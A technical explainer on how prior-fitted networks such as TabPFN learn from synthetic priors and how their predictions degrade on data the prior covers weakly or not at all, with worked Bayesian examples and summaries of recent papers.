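# How prior-fitted networks fail on data their synthetic prior does not cover

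## What a prior-fitted network is, and four ways data can fall outside its prior

A prior-fitted network (PFN) is a neural network that learns a general prediction procedure from millions of artificial datasets. Its main use is on tables in which each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan application, and each column is a feature, except for one column, the label, which has missing values. The user gives the network the rows with known labels, called the context, and the rows to predict, called the query. The network returns a probability distribution for each missing label in a single forward pass, without changing its weights, whereas conventional machine learning fits a new model to every table.

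*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method. The best-known PFN is TabPFN, which researchers in Freiburg published in 2022 and the company Prior Labs now develops. Its first version handled a thousand rows of clean numbers. In its technical report *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs claims first place among 89 methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real tables. The company also acknowledges that earlier models of this kind were strong on clean tables but fell behind tuned conventional models on tables with many rows or many columns, and on tables where the query rows came from a later period or a different group than the context.

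A PFN's performance on a given table depends heavily on the artificial datasets it was pretrained on. The prior is the distribution those datasets are drawn from.

### The training loop

In this literature, a task is one complete data-generating process, meaning a rule that produces feature rows and their labels, including noise. The prior is a probability distribution over tasks. In practice it is a computer program that makes random choices, and each run yields one task. Müller and colleagues require only that the prior can be sampled. This is a weaker requirement than that of Markov chain Monte Carlo, the standard sampling method for Bayesian inference, which needs a formula for the probability of each explanation given the data, at least up to a constant. Nobody can write down that formula for a complicated generator.

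Pretraining repeats four steps:

1. Draw a task from the prior.
2. Draw a dataset from the task, that is, a table of rows with their labels.
3. Hide the labels of some rows. These rows become the query, and the others form the context.
4. Compute the network's predicted distribution for each hidden label, take minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label, and adjust the weights slightly to make that number smaller.

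The quantity in the last step is the cross-entropy loss, or log loss. A probability of 0.9 on the true label gives a loss of about 0.1 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The number of context rows varies at random between datasets, so a single network learns to predict from both short and long contexts.

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *TabPFN*, ran this loop for 18,000 batches of 512 datasets, or about 9.2 million datasets, which took 20 hours on eight graphics cards. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained the second version on around 100 million datasets over two weeks. After training, the weights stay fixed, and every user gets the same network.

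### Why the loop produces Bayesian predictions

Imagine a forecaster who knows the prior exactly and has unlimited computing power. Given a context $D$, this forecaster would weigh each task $t$ by Bayes' theorem, with $p(t \mid D)$ proportional to $p(D \mid t)\,p(t)$, and then average the predictions of all tasks under those weights:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, t)\, p(t \mid D)\, dt$$

This average is the posterior predictive distribution for the query row $x$. No other prediction has a lower expected log loss when the task comes from the prior.

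The proof that the training loop aims at this distribution takes a few lines, and it needs one more definition. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a true distribution $p$ to a prediction $q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

which is the average extra log loss from predicting with $q$ when $p$ is true. For a fair coin and a forecast of 90% heads, it comes to 0.51 nats per toss. It is never negative, it equals zero only when the two distributions agree, and it is infinite if $q$ rules out something that can happen.

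Write $q_\theta$ for the network with weights $\theta$. The loss in the training loop is

$$\ell(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(D,x,y)\sim\text{prior}}\left[-\log q_\theta(y \mid x, D)\right]$$

Now hold $D$ and $x$ fixed. Among all prior datasets with this context and this query row, the hidden label follows $p(y \mid x, D)$, the posterior predictive distribution. The expected loss at that point therefore splits in two:

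$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x, D)\log q_\theta(y \mid x, D) = H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, D)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, D)\,\|\,q_\theta(\cdot \mid x, D)\big)$$

The first term, the entropy $H$, measures how unpredictable the label is even for the ideal forecaster, and the weights have no influence on it. Averaging over contexts and query rows gives

$$\ell(\theta) = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_{(D,x)\sim\text{prior}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, D)\,\|\,q_\theta(\cdot \mid x, D)\big)\right]$$

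so the loss is lowest when the network's output equals the posterior predictive distribution. Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, states the same result as a theorem about classification: among all functions from datasets to label probabilities, the posterior predictive distribution has the highest expected log-likelihood.

The guarantee has two gaps. One is approximation error, the distance between the network's output and the posterior predictive distribution. Nagler points out that normally no setting of the network's weights matches that distribution, and that real training stops short of the optimum.

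The other gap is that the last expectation averages only over contexts and query rows drawn from the prior. If the prior assigns a dataset zero probability, the network's output on it doesn't affect the loss, so training doesn't constrain that output. If the probability is tiny, the constraint is weak. Suppose one family of datasets makes up a millionth of the prior and the network's predictions on it are 5 nats worse than optimal. This adds only 0.000005 nats to the loss, and the 9.2 million datasets used to train the first TabPFN would have contained about nine members of the family.

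A PFN can approximate the exact posterior predictive distribution very well on data its prior covers. Müller and colleagues pretrained a PFN on Gaussian processes, a class of random smooth functions for which this distribution has an exact formula, and found the network's means and confidence intervals virtually indistinguishable from the exact ones. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a stricter comparison, using priors built from two, five or ten random components and chosen so that even the exact Bayes estimator makes sizeable errors. The gap between the transformer's outputs and that estimator was much smaller than the gap between the estimator and the best achievable result.

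A PFN can still approximate poorly on data that its prior covers. In *Position*, Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025) pretrained a PFN on coin flips, with a random bias for each coin, then gave it contexts that consisted only of heads. The correct probability of another head rises as heads accumulate. If all biases are initially equally likely, it is 3/4 after two heads and 11/12 after ten. The network could not track this rise because a transformer of this design averages over its context rows without numbering them, and the average of identical rows is the same for two as for ten. Every dataset in the experiment was an ordinary draw from the prior, so the failure is entirely approximation error.

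### The prior for tables

A prior for tabular data has to resemble the wide variety of real tables, and TabPFN's prior generates that variety from random structural causal models. A structural causal model is a set of variables in a directed graph without loops, where each variable is a function of its parents plus random noise. To make a dataset, the generator draws a graph and a function for each node, then picks some nodes as features and one as the label. For each row, it samples new noise and computes the value of every node. The label may be an effect of some features and a cause of others.

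In the first TabPFN, Hollmann and colleagues drew half the datasets from such models and half from Bayesian neural networks, which have random architectures and weights and map random inputs to a label. Both halves favour simple models, with few nodes in the graphs and few parameters in the networks. Both generators produce numerical labels, so a last step cuts the number line at random points and turns the intervals into up to ten classes.

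The 2025 version dropped the even mixture and made the causal graphs more varied. Their edges now use small neural networks with various activation functions (including sine and modulo), steps that turn numbers into categories, and decision trees, which produce the abrupt, rule-like dependencies common in business data. The generator also removes some values from the tables so that the network learns to handle missing data. Later versions extended this scheme. The additions in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) include spatial structure, rows that depend on earlier rows, and tasks whose query rows lie outside the range of the context.

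Alongside the prior, each version comes with stated limits on the size of a table.

| Model | Rows | Columns | Classes | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (2022) | 1,000 | 100, numerical only | 10 | range of the paper's main tests |
| TabPFN v2 (2025) | 10,000 | 500 | 10 | range of the paper's main tests |
| TabPFN-2.5 (2025) | 50,000 | 2,000 | fixed by the output layer; more through a wrapper | recommended maximum |
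| TabPFN-3 (2026) | 1,000,000, or 100,000, or 1,000 | 200, or 2,000, or 20,000 respectively | 160 | range with benchmark support; the class limit is hard |

TabPFN-3.5 raises the column limit to 6,000 at a million rows. These row and column limits are less strict than they look, and Prior Labs sometimes repeats them inconsistently. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) recommends at most 50,000 rows but calls the limit "not strict" and reports good results up to 100,000. The TabPFN-3 report then lists the older model's limit as 100,000. The TabPFN-3.5 report lists TabPFN-3 with 2,000 columns at a million rows, ten times as many as TabPFN-3's own report supports at that row count. A review, *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), calls all such limits soft.

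These size limits also reflect what was tested and recommended, which may differ from the table sizes used in pretraining. For the first TabPFN, the two are nearly the same. Nagler reports that its pretraining contexts had between 1 and 1,023 rows, with every size equally likely. Hollmann and colleagues designed TabPFN v2's architecture to extrapolate to larger tables than those in pretraining, and it can process 5 million rows of ten features on a single data-centre graphics card. The software's arithmetic still works beyond the pretraining range, so a user can exceed that range without seeing any sign of it in the output.

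### Four ways to fall outside

The support of a prior is the set of tasks that it can produce or approach arbitrarily closely. The definition includes tasks that the prior can approach because most priors contain a continuum of tasks, each with probability zero on its own. If a prior draws straight lines with normally distributed slopes, its support contains lines of every slope but no parabolas. The boundary of the support is much harder to locate when the prior exists only as a long program. In their 2025 paper, Müller and colleagues list as a drawback of PFNs that the support is less well defined than in other Bayesian methods, which makes it less clear which data the networks suit.

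Prior misspecification is a mismatch between the prior and the tasks the network is used on. Its mildest form is *low weight*, where the true task is in the prior's support but has very little probability. For example, a table might contain 300 readings from a vibration sensor, with time as the only feature and displacement as the label, where the displacement oscillates eighty times. A prior with sine functions can produce such a table, but may do so rarely. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-2.5 performed well on sinusoidal data in general but struggled with high frequencies, which the company then addressed in the prior of TabPFN-3.

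When the prior gives the true explanation low weight, an exact Bayesian needs more data but still reaches the right answer eventually. Suppose the prior odds are a million to one against fast oscillations relative to the best rival explanation, and each row favours fast oscillations by 0.1 nats on average. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so the odds are even after about 140 rows and favour the true explanation after that. For a prior-fitted network, low weight also means less training on such data. Müller and colleagues observe that the computation spent on learning a kind of dataset is proportional to its probability in the prior, and that common priors favour simple functions. A network that has trained on only nine examples of fast oscillations may predict them badly however many rows the context holds.

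With a *missing task*, the task that generated the data is outside the prior's support. For example, Müller and colleagues print a small program in the same paper that draws a random weight for each feature and sets the label to the weighted sum of the features plus noise. A PFN with this prior might receive 200 rows in which the label is the square of a single feature, a curve that no linear task generates. The noise makes every such table possible under the prior, though extremely improbable, so Bayes' theorem still returns an answer. That answer settles on the KL-closest task, the one in the support with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, which here is a flat line at zero. The first TabPFN has similar gaps. Its generator makes the rows of a table independently of one another, which leaves out a shop's daily sales if each day's figure depends on the day before.

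When the prior excludes a task, exact Bayesian inference cannot recover it, and training gives the network no reliable target for it either. But the two may fail differently. Müller and colleagues note that PFNs sometimes generalise beyond the support of their prior, as other neural networks do beyond their training data, and that nobody yet understands when this happens.

The third mismatch, *unseen shape*, concerns the size of the table. Suppose a table contains 20,000 loan applications with 30 numerical columns and two classes, and the process that produced it is inside the prior of the first TabPFN. Exact Bayesian inference would benefit from the extra rows, because the posterior predictive distribution is defined for any number of rows and sharpens as rows are added. But the network's pretraining stopped at 1,023 rows. Nagler argues that at unseen sizes there is no reason to expect the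 network's outputs to match Bayesian predictions under any prior, although he notes that the first TabPFN's accuracy kept improving on larger contexts.

Columns and classes are less clear-cut than rows. The generator draws the number of classes as part of the task, so a table with 25 classes has probability zero under a prior that stops at ten. An exact Bayesian using that prior unchanged could not compute a posterior once an eleventh class appeared in the context. Most people would extend the generator to 25 classes, but a network with ten outputs cannot handle the extra classes without a workaround, such as splitting the problem into several smaller ones.

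*Distribution shift* means that the context and the query follow different distributions. Suppose the context is 2,000 patients from two city hospitals, labeled with a diagnosis, and the query is patients from a rural hospital who are on average twenty years older. If age and test results predict the diagnosis in the same way everywhere, an unusual age only makes the forecast from exact inference less certain, because the posterior predictive distribution already takes each patient's features into account. This reasoning holds when the prior treats the distribution of the features and the rule for the labels as independent. Nagler attributes this independence to the first two PFN priors. It clearly holds for random networks with random inputs, but it is harder to see for causal graphs. There, one graph generates both the features and the label, so the query features carry some information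 about the rule, and a shift in them can mislead inference.

If the rural hospital applies a different threshold for the same diagnosis, the rule has changed, and both the network and an exact Bayesian whose prior assumes one rule for the whole table will make errors. Even a milder shift, where only the ages differ, can cause errors in the network's predictions. The basic training loop draws query rows from the same distribution as the context, so pretraining includes few query rows that are far from every context row.

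All four mismatches depend on the particular prior, and designers keep changing what their priors cover. TabPFN-3's prior includes tasks with shifted query rows. For TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs added synthetic tables whose query rows come from a different group than the context rows, as in the rural hospital example. A new hospital can fall within such a prior if the synthetic groups differ from one another in roughly the way real hospitals do.

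## What exact Bayesian inference does when the true task is missing from the prior

A PFN is trained to match the exact posterior predictive distribution, so any error in that distribution would remain even if the network matched it perfectly. These errors are easier to study than the network's own because we can calculate them by hand for a small prior.

If the true task is missing from the prior, Bayes' theorem still assigns weights that add up to one across the tasks in the support, even as the context grows. These weights measure how well each task explains the labels relative to the others, so they can look normal when every task is wrong.

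### Convergence to the KL-closest task

To see where the weights end up, compare two tasks $t$ and $t'$. Each row changes the log-odds between them by $\log p(y \mid x, t) - \log p(y \mid x, t')$. If the rows are independent draws from a true distribution $p_0$, the average change per row approaches a difference of two KL divergences:

$$\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(D \mid t)}{p(D \mid t')} \;\to\; \mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, t') - \mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, t)$$

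If $t$ is closer to the truth, the odds in its favour grow exponentially with the number of rows. This suggests that the KL-closest task eventually takes all the weight. Nagler proves that, as rows accumulate, the posterior predictive distribution converges with probability one to the label distribution of the KL-closest task. Berk proved an early result of this kind in 1966, and Nagler's proof builds on a 2013 result by De Blasi and Walker.

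Besides independent rows, the theorem requires two conditions. First, a single task in the support must be closest to the truth, at a finite divergence. (Nagler's appendix puts the truth second in the divergence, apparently by mistake, since the likelihood argument above needs it first.) Second, the prior must not spread its probability too thinly over dissimilar tasks. For every exponent $\alpha$ between 0 and 1/2, it must be possible to cover the support with small sets of nearly indistinguishable tasks so that the sets' prior probabilities, each raised to the power $\alpha$, have a finite sum. A power below one enlarges small probabilities (a millionth becomes a hundredth when $\alpha$ is 1/3), so a prior with a very long tail of complex tasks can fail this second condition. A prior with finitely many tasks always satisfies it. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Nagler leaves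 the rate for TabPFN's causal-graph prior as an open question.

When two candidates in the prior are equally close to the truth, the posterior does not settle on either. Suppose the prior contains one coin that lands heads 40% of the time and another that does so 60% of the time, and the actual coin is fair. The two coins are equally far from the truth, so the log-odds between them follow a random walk with no drift and steps of 0.405 nats. After 100 tosses they are typically about 4 nats from zero, which means odds of about 57 to 1 for the 60% coin if there were more heads, or for the 40% coin if there were more tails. With more tosses, the odds tend to become more lopsided, but the favoured coin still changes from time to time.

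Concentration can also go wrong in a less artificial setting. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2017), Grünwald and van Ommen simulated regression data whose noise varied from row to row, while every model in the prior assumed constant noise. The prior included a simple model that predicted well, but as the sample grew, the posterior moved its weight to worse models with more and more terms. They argue that this happens because an average of many bad models can have a lower log loss than the best single model. As a remedy, they raise the likelihood to a power below one, which slows the updating.

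The KL-closest task also depends on where the feature values lie. In the earlier example of a squared feature under a linear prior, the closest task is the flat line at zero when the feature is symmetric around zero, but a line through the origin with slope 0.75 when the feature is uniform between 0 and 1. Two users with the same process can therefore get different wrong answers because they sampled different ranges. The theorem covers only query rows from the same distribution as the context.

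### A fair coin and two wrong candidates

Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, illustrate the convergence with a prior of two coins, one with a 0.3 probability of heads and the other with 0.6. The true coin is again fair. The divergences are

$$\mathrm{KL}(0.5 \,\|\, 0.3) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.7} = 0.087$$

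$$\mathrm{KL}(0.5 \,\|\, 0.6) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.6} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.4} = 0.020$$

so the 0.6 coin gains 0.067 nats per toss on average. After 100 tosses the expected log-odds are 6.7 nats, or about 800 to 1.

With equal prior weights, the forecast before any toss is 0.45, the average of the two candidates. Its excess loss over a forecaster who knows the coin is fair is 0.005 nats. As tosses accumulate, the forecast approaches 0.6 and the excess loss rises to 0.020 nats, four times its initial value.

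Weights of one third on 0.3 and two thirds on 0.6 give a perfect forecast of 0.5, and the expected log-odds match these weights after about ten tosses. But the weights are probabilities that each coin is the real one, so further tosses keep changing them.

Individual sequences vary around this average path. About 14% of sequences of 100 tosses contain 44 heads or fewer, and in these the posterior still favours the 0.3 coin. These sequences raise the average excess loss after 100 tosses to about 0.024 nats, slightly above its limit. By 1,000 tosses, the posterior favours the 0.3 coin in fewer than one sequence in 2,000.

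In the heading for their discussion of this example, Müller and colleagues write that Bayesian models with misspecified priors "become exponentially worse". The odds between the candidates grow exponentially, but the expected excess loss per toss never exceeds 0.087 nats, because every forecast lies between 0.3 and 0.6. The cumulative excess grows only linearly, to about 20 nats over 1,000 tosses. The posterior's uncertainty estimate does get exponentially worse, because the probability of anything other than the 0.6 coin shrinks towards zero even though that coin is wrong.

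A bounded loss can still be large. In a regression where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a prediction that uses the same standard deviation but misses the true mean by 0.5 adds an average of 12.5 nats of log loss per row.

### What averaging adds, and why more data can remove it

A posterior predictive distribution averages over tasks, so it can have a shape that no single task in the prior has. Müller and colleagues give several examples. With a prior of only step functions, data along a sloped line produce a smooth prediction, because many steps could have generated the points. With a prior of sine curves that share one frequency but differ in phase, data from a sine curve of another frequency produce a nearly flat prediction. With a prior split evenly between sine curves and sloped lines, data from a slightly sloped sine curve produce a prediction with both the wave and the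 slope.

These generalisations depend on continuing uncertainty between tasks, and more data can remove that uncertainty. In the mixture of sines and lines, the exact posterior starts with a good prediction of the sloped sine and converges to a wrong one as points accumulate. (The trained network still predicted a sloped sine at that stage, so it had departed from its own target.)

In another of their examples, the true function steps up and later steps down, but every function in the prior has a single step. An equal mixture of two single-step functions has exactly the right mean, but the posterior does not converge to that mixture. The posterior's prediction is much too flat, and more data does not correct it.

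For example, suppose the true mean is 0 on the outer thirds of an interval and 0.5 on the middle third, with the paper's noise level of 0.1. One function in the required mixture rises from −0.5 to 0.5 at the first edge, and the other falls from 0.5 to −0.5 at the second. Each misses by 0.5 on two thirds of the rows, which lowers its log-likelihood by an average of 8.3 nats per row relative to the true mean. A single step from 0 to 0.25 at the first edge misses by only 0.25 on two thirds of the rows, which lowers its log-likelihood by 2.1 nats per row. After ten rows, the expected odds against either of the required functions are about $10^{27}$ to 1. Bayes' theorem scores each function separately on the whole dataset and never scores the pair. The step from 0 to 0.25 ties with its mirror image, and their average is 0.125 on the outer thirds and 0.25 on the middle third, which is too flat.

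Whether abandoning the mixture is a failure depends on how the prediction is used. On the outer thirds, the required mixture predicts a label near −0.5 or near 0.5 with equal probability and gives almost no probability to values near 0, where the labels are. It incurs about 6 nats of log loss per row, so dropping it helps a user who cares about log loss and hurts only a user who wants the mean alone. In the coin example, by contrast, the abandoned mixture was a perfect forecast by log loss too.

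The same paper fits a Gaussian process to a step function, using 10 to 400 evenly spaced points. Functions drawn from the prior vary smoothly over a length scale of 0.4, and the noise level is 0.1. With few points, the 95% interval mostly contains the step. With more points, the interval narrows around a curve that is too smooth to follow the jump.

The formula for the Gaussian process's uncertainty explains the narrowing. With fixed settings, the variance of the function at a query point $x$ is

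$$k(x,x) - k_x^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_x$$

where $k$ is the prior covariance between function values, $K$ collects the covariances among the context points, $k_x$ collects those between the context and the query, and $\sigma$ is the noise level. No label appears anywhere in the expression. The interval has the same width whether the fitted curve passes through the data or misses them badly.

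Müller and colleagues treat the step function as outside the prior's support because no task in the prior has exactly that mean. Under the broader definition from the previous section, the step is inside the support, because a smooth curve can follow it everywhere except in a very narrow interval around the jump. But the prior gives extremely little weight to functions that rise so abruptly, so at 400 points this low-weight task resembles a missing one.

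### What a small prior weight costs

There is an exact limit on how much damage low weight can do to log loss, and its derivation takes two lines. Let an exact Bayesian predict each label $y_i$ from the rows before it, $D_{<i}$. By the chain rule of probability, the product of these predictions equals the probability of all the labels under the prior, which is a weighted sum over tasks:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, D_{<i}) = \sum_s p(s)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, s) \;\geq\; w\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, t)$$

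The inequality keeps only the term for one task $t$ with prior weight $w$, and it holds because the other terms can't be negative. Taking minus the logarithm of both ends gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(y_i \mid x_i, D_{<i}) \;\leq\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(y_i \mid x_i, t) + \log\frac{1}{w}$$

So the Bayesian's total log loss exceeds that of any task $t$ in the prior by at most $\log(1/w)$, where $w$ is the prior weight of $t$. The derivation assumes that features carry no information about the rule for the labels, as in Nagler's account of the early PFN priors. The bound holds for every dataset and every task in the prior at once, whatever the source of the data. If the prior is continuous, a small region of similar tasks with total weight $w$ replaces $t$, and the bound is relative to the region's average loss.

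| Prior weight of the task | Largest total excess, in nats | Per row, over 100 rows | Per row, over 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 6.9 | 0.069 | 0.007 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 20.7 | 0.21 | 0.021 |
| $10^{-30}$ | 69.1 | 0.69 | 0.069 |
| $10^{-300}$ | 691 | 6.9 | 0.69 |
| 0 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

If the prior gives a task weight $w$, the total log loss of exact Bayesian inference is at most $\ln(1/w)$ nats higher than the loss from predicting with that task alone. For a weight of $10^{-30}$, this margin is about 69 nats. Forecasting 50% on every row of a two-class table has a log loss of 0.69 nats per row, or 69 nats over 100 rows, so the guarantee is useless at 100 rows but informative at 1,000. A weight of $10^{-300}$ needs ten times as many rows for the same guarantee per row.

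The bound applies to a running total, but a PFN user usually makes predictions at one context size. It still limits how many context sizes can have a large expected excess loss. If $t$ is the true task, the expected excess at each size is a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative. With a weight of $10^{-9}$, these excesses sum to at most 20.7 nats, so at most 207 sizes can have an expected excess above 0.1 nats, however long the table becomes. The bound does not identify those sizes, and it applies only to exact inference, not to a network that has probably never trained on such a task.

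When the true task is missing, $w$ is zero and the bound is infinite. Applying the bound to the KL-closest task in the prior instead limits the expected total excess loss over the truth to $n$ times that task's divergence plus the logarithm of one over its weight. In the coin example with 1,000 tosses, the divergence term is 20.4 nats and the weight term is 0.7. A missing task therefore adds loss with every row, whereas the loss from a low weight has a fixed maximum for the whole table.

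In *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) draw the same distinction for loss averaged over many tasks. They compare the true distribution of tasks with the learner's prior. If both give probability zero to the same sets of tasks, the extra loss from using the wrong prior is at most the KL divergence between the two, divided by the number of rows. A prior centred on the wrong values meets this condition, so the extra loss vanishes as the table grows.

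In one example of a missing task, the data come from a linear regression with $d$ independent features, but the prior fixes the last feature's weight at zero. However much data is available, an error of $1/(2d\sigma^2)$ per row remains, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With ten features and $\sigma = 0.1$, this error is 5 nats per row.

Jeon and Van Roy then change only the noise level in the prior, raising it to cover the effect of the omitted feature as well. The remaining error falls to $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + 1/(d\sigma^2))$, or 1.2 nats in the same example. The learner still cannot use the tenth feature, but it no longer makes precise predictions that the data contradict. If the prior includes a range of noise levels, inference should favor the higher one without manual tuning, because the task with more noise is closer to the truth in KL divergence. Varying the noise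 is therefore a simple way to protect a prior against omissions its designer did not foresee.

The guarantee covers only log loss. In Grünwald and van Ommen's simulations, the bound held, but the squared error of the fitted curve was much larger than that of the best model in the prior. A small excess in log loss can also accompany a serious error in a quantity later computed from the predictions.

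### Prior-induced confounding bias

A practical example of such a quantity is the average treatment effect in causal inference, which is the difference between the average outcome if everybody received a treatment and if nobody did. Doctors may give a drug mainly to sicker patients, so comparing treated and untreated patients in hospital records mixes the drug's effect with the difference in health between the two groups. This is called confounding, and a model of the outcome can remove it if the records contain every relevant patient characteristic.

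In *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026) measured the amount of confounding in data drawn from the priors of TabPFN and two PFNs pretrained specifically for causal questions, CausalPFN and CausalFM. They drew 512 datasets of 10,000 rows from each prior. For each dataset, they computed the true average treatment effect minus the unadjusted difference in average outcome between treated and untreated rows, in standard deviations of the outcome. TabPFN's prior has no treatments, so they generated treatment assignments in the style of its classification data.

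The values clustered tightly around zero for all three networks. The paper's intuitive explanation, which it gives for Bayesian priors in general, is that the prior draws the outcome rule and the treatment rule separately, and the two rarely depend on the same columns. Strong confounding requires both rules to depend on the same columns. Such a prior can include strongly confounded datasets in its support but give them so little weight that the estimated effect is biased towards the plain comparison.

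The bias barely increases log loss. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the predictions for treated and untreated patients are each off by 0.05 in opposite directions, so the estimated effect is wrong by 0.1. The extra loss is 0.00125 nats per row. If the prior favours the nearly unconfounded explanation by 100 to 1, it takes about 3,700 rows to bring the odds to even.

More data may not correct the stated uncertainty either. Melnychuk and colleagues distinguish ordinary consistency, where the estimate converges to the true effect, from frequentist consistency, a stricter property where the posterior for the effect converges to the distribution of an efficient classical estimator. A PFN whose prior covers a wide enough range of confounding can be consistent in the ordinary sense but not the stricter one. Its bias then shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$, the rate at which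 a typical interval narrows. If the bias shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, for example, going from 100 to 10,000 rows cuts the interval to a tenth of its width but the bias only to about a third, so the interval becomes more likely to miss the true effect. For some very general priors that impose no smoothness, the bias may never vanish.

Their main simulation uses a fixed, strong confounding of about −0.5 standard deviations. Patients have 25 independent, normally distributed features. Five influence both treatment and outcome, five influence only the outcome, and the treatment effect is the sum of the squares of another five. The untreated outcome is a quadratic function of the features, and the treatment probability is nonlinear. They varied the training set from 100 to 10,000 rows and ran each setting 40 times.

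One of their measures records where the true effect falls within each posterior, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the posteriors are well calibrated, these positions are spread evenly over that range. The score is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the positions and a uniform one. Intervals that are merely too narrow miss the truth about equally often on either side, which gives a score near 0.5. A score near 1 means the truth lies beyond the same end almost every time, which indicates bias.

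CausalPFN, with its outputs used directly, scored 0.965 at 100 rows and 1.000 at every larger size. Its pretraining included tables of up to about 2,000 rows, so an unfamiliar table size cannot explain the scores at 500 and 1,000. TabPFN's posteriors for the effect came from repeatedly sampling and adding artificial rows. Its score improved slowly, falling from 0.855 at 500 rows to 0.560 at 5,000 and 0.305 at 10,000, as one would expect from a bias that eventually vanishes.

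Melnychuk and colleagues also tested a correction that uses estimated treatment probabilities to reweight the model's prediction errors and adds their average to the estimated effect. It reduced TabPFN's score to 0.340 at 500 rows and 0.330 at 1,000. They describe the correction as an improvement up to 5,000 rows, but in their results for TabPFN the corrected score at that size is worse, 0.820 against 0.560. They attribute the reversal to TabPFN's poor estimates of treatment probabilities near 0 and 1 on large tables, which is a fault of the network rather than of exact inference.

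A second test used 77 partly synthetic datasets with real patient features and varying amounts of confounding. Most had less than 0.25 standard deviations of confounding, in line with what the priors produce, and the correction changed CausalPFN's pooled results little. On datasets above roughly 0.25, the correction almost always improved both networks' estimates. These results are consistent with the prior causing the bias, but they don't show how much of the bias exact inference would also have, because a prior that rarely produces strong confounding also gives the network little training on it. The authors consider the exact size of the prior's contribution intractable for PFNs.

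## What a trained network does where its training data gave no guidance

A real PFN has approximation error in addition to the errors exact inference would make. The approximation error can be very large on datasets that are rare under the prior while barely changing the training loss.

### How little the loss guarantees for rare datasets

Suppose the network's predictions have an average KL divergence of $e$ nats from the exact posterior predictive distribution, where the average runs over datasets and query rows from the prior. Take any family of datasets with total prior probability $d$, and let $\bar{K}$ be the network's average divergence within that family. KL divergences are never negative, so good predictions elsewhere cannot cancel bad ones inside the family:

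$$e \;\geq\; d\,\bar{K} \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \bar{K} \;\leq\; \frac{e}{d}$$

With $e = 0.001$, the network is nearly perfect on typical data. But for a family that makes up only $d = 0.000001$ of the prior, the ceiling on the average divergence is 1,000 nats per prediction. That rules out almost nothing, since an even forecast over ten classes is at most 2.3 nats from the exact answer. With two classes, an even forecast is at most 0.69 nats away, and the loss guarantees a lower average divergence than that only for families that make up more than about 0.14% of the prior.

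The real error may be far below this worst-case ceiling, because networks often apply what they learned on common datasets to similar rare ones. But that depends on the architecture and the training run, and minimizing the average loss doesn't guarantee it.

The $\log(1/w)$ bound on total excess loss therefore holds for the exact posterior but may not hold for the network. The proof requires that the predictions for successive rows multiply to the joint probability of all the labels under the prior. A network makes each prediction separately, so on unfamiliar data the product of its predictions may not equal that probability.

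*BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), which describes software for training networks on simulations, compares such networks with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). An MCMC sampler that converges returns the posterior of the assumed model, even when that model describes reality badly. A trained network's output can deviate from that posterior, and may then not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update. The network's errors, unlike those of MCMC, can't be worked out from the prior.

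In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) compared a PFN with an MCMC reference on data from the prior. They took realistic feature tables from the generator behind TabICL, an openly published tabular foundation model, and produced the labels with random neural networks of two hidden layers. This kept the problem simple enough for MCMC, which they ran with 24 chains per task. The reference's log loss was only slightly lower than the PFN's, and a small share of the inputs accounted for most of the difference.

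Even within the prior, the gap was also larger at context sizes that were rarer in pretraining. The PFN deviated at small contexts when all sizes were equally likely, and at large contexts when the sizes followed a log-uniform distribution, which favours small ones. If sizes run from 1 to 1,000, equal probabilities put 1% of the datasets at ten rows or fewer, while a log-uniform distribution puts about a third there.

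If the prior gives a dataset probability zero, approximation error is undefined, because Bayes' theorem would divide by zero and there is no posterior to approximate. For tasks outside the prior's support, Hülskamp and colleagues compare the network with the task in the prior that is closest to the true task in KL divergence. The difference can be negative, which means the network predicts better than any single task in its prior.

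### Networks that agree in training and differ elsewhere

In the paper with the two-coin example, Müller and colleagues also trained 100 small networks that differed only in their random seed. These were ordinary classifiers, not PFNs, and their training data contained only two distinct examples, input 0 with label 0 and input 1 with label 1. All 100 networks predicted well at 0 and 1, but their predictions for inputs in between varied widely from network to network.

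The training data define no correct answer at 0.5, so it makes little sense to call these departures helpful or harmful. The prediction there depends on the seed. A user with only one network would get a definite probability and could not tell that another seed would have given a different one.

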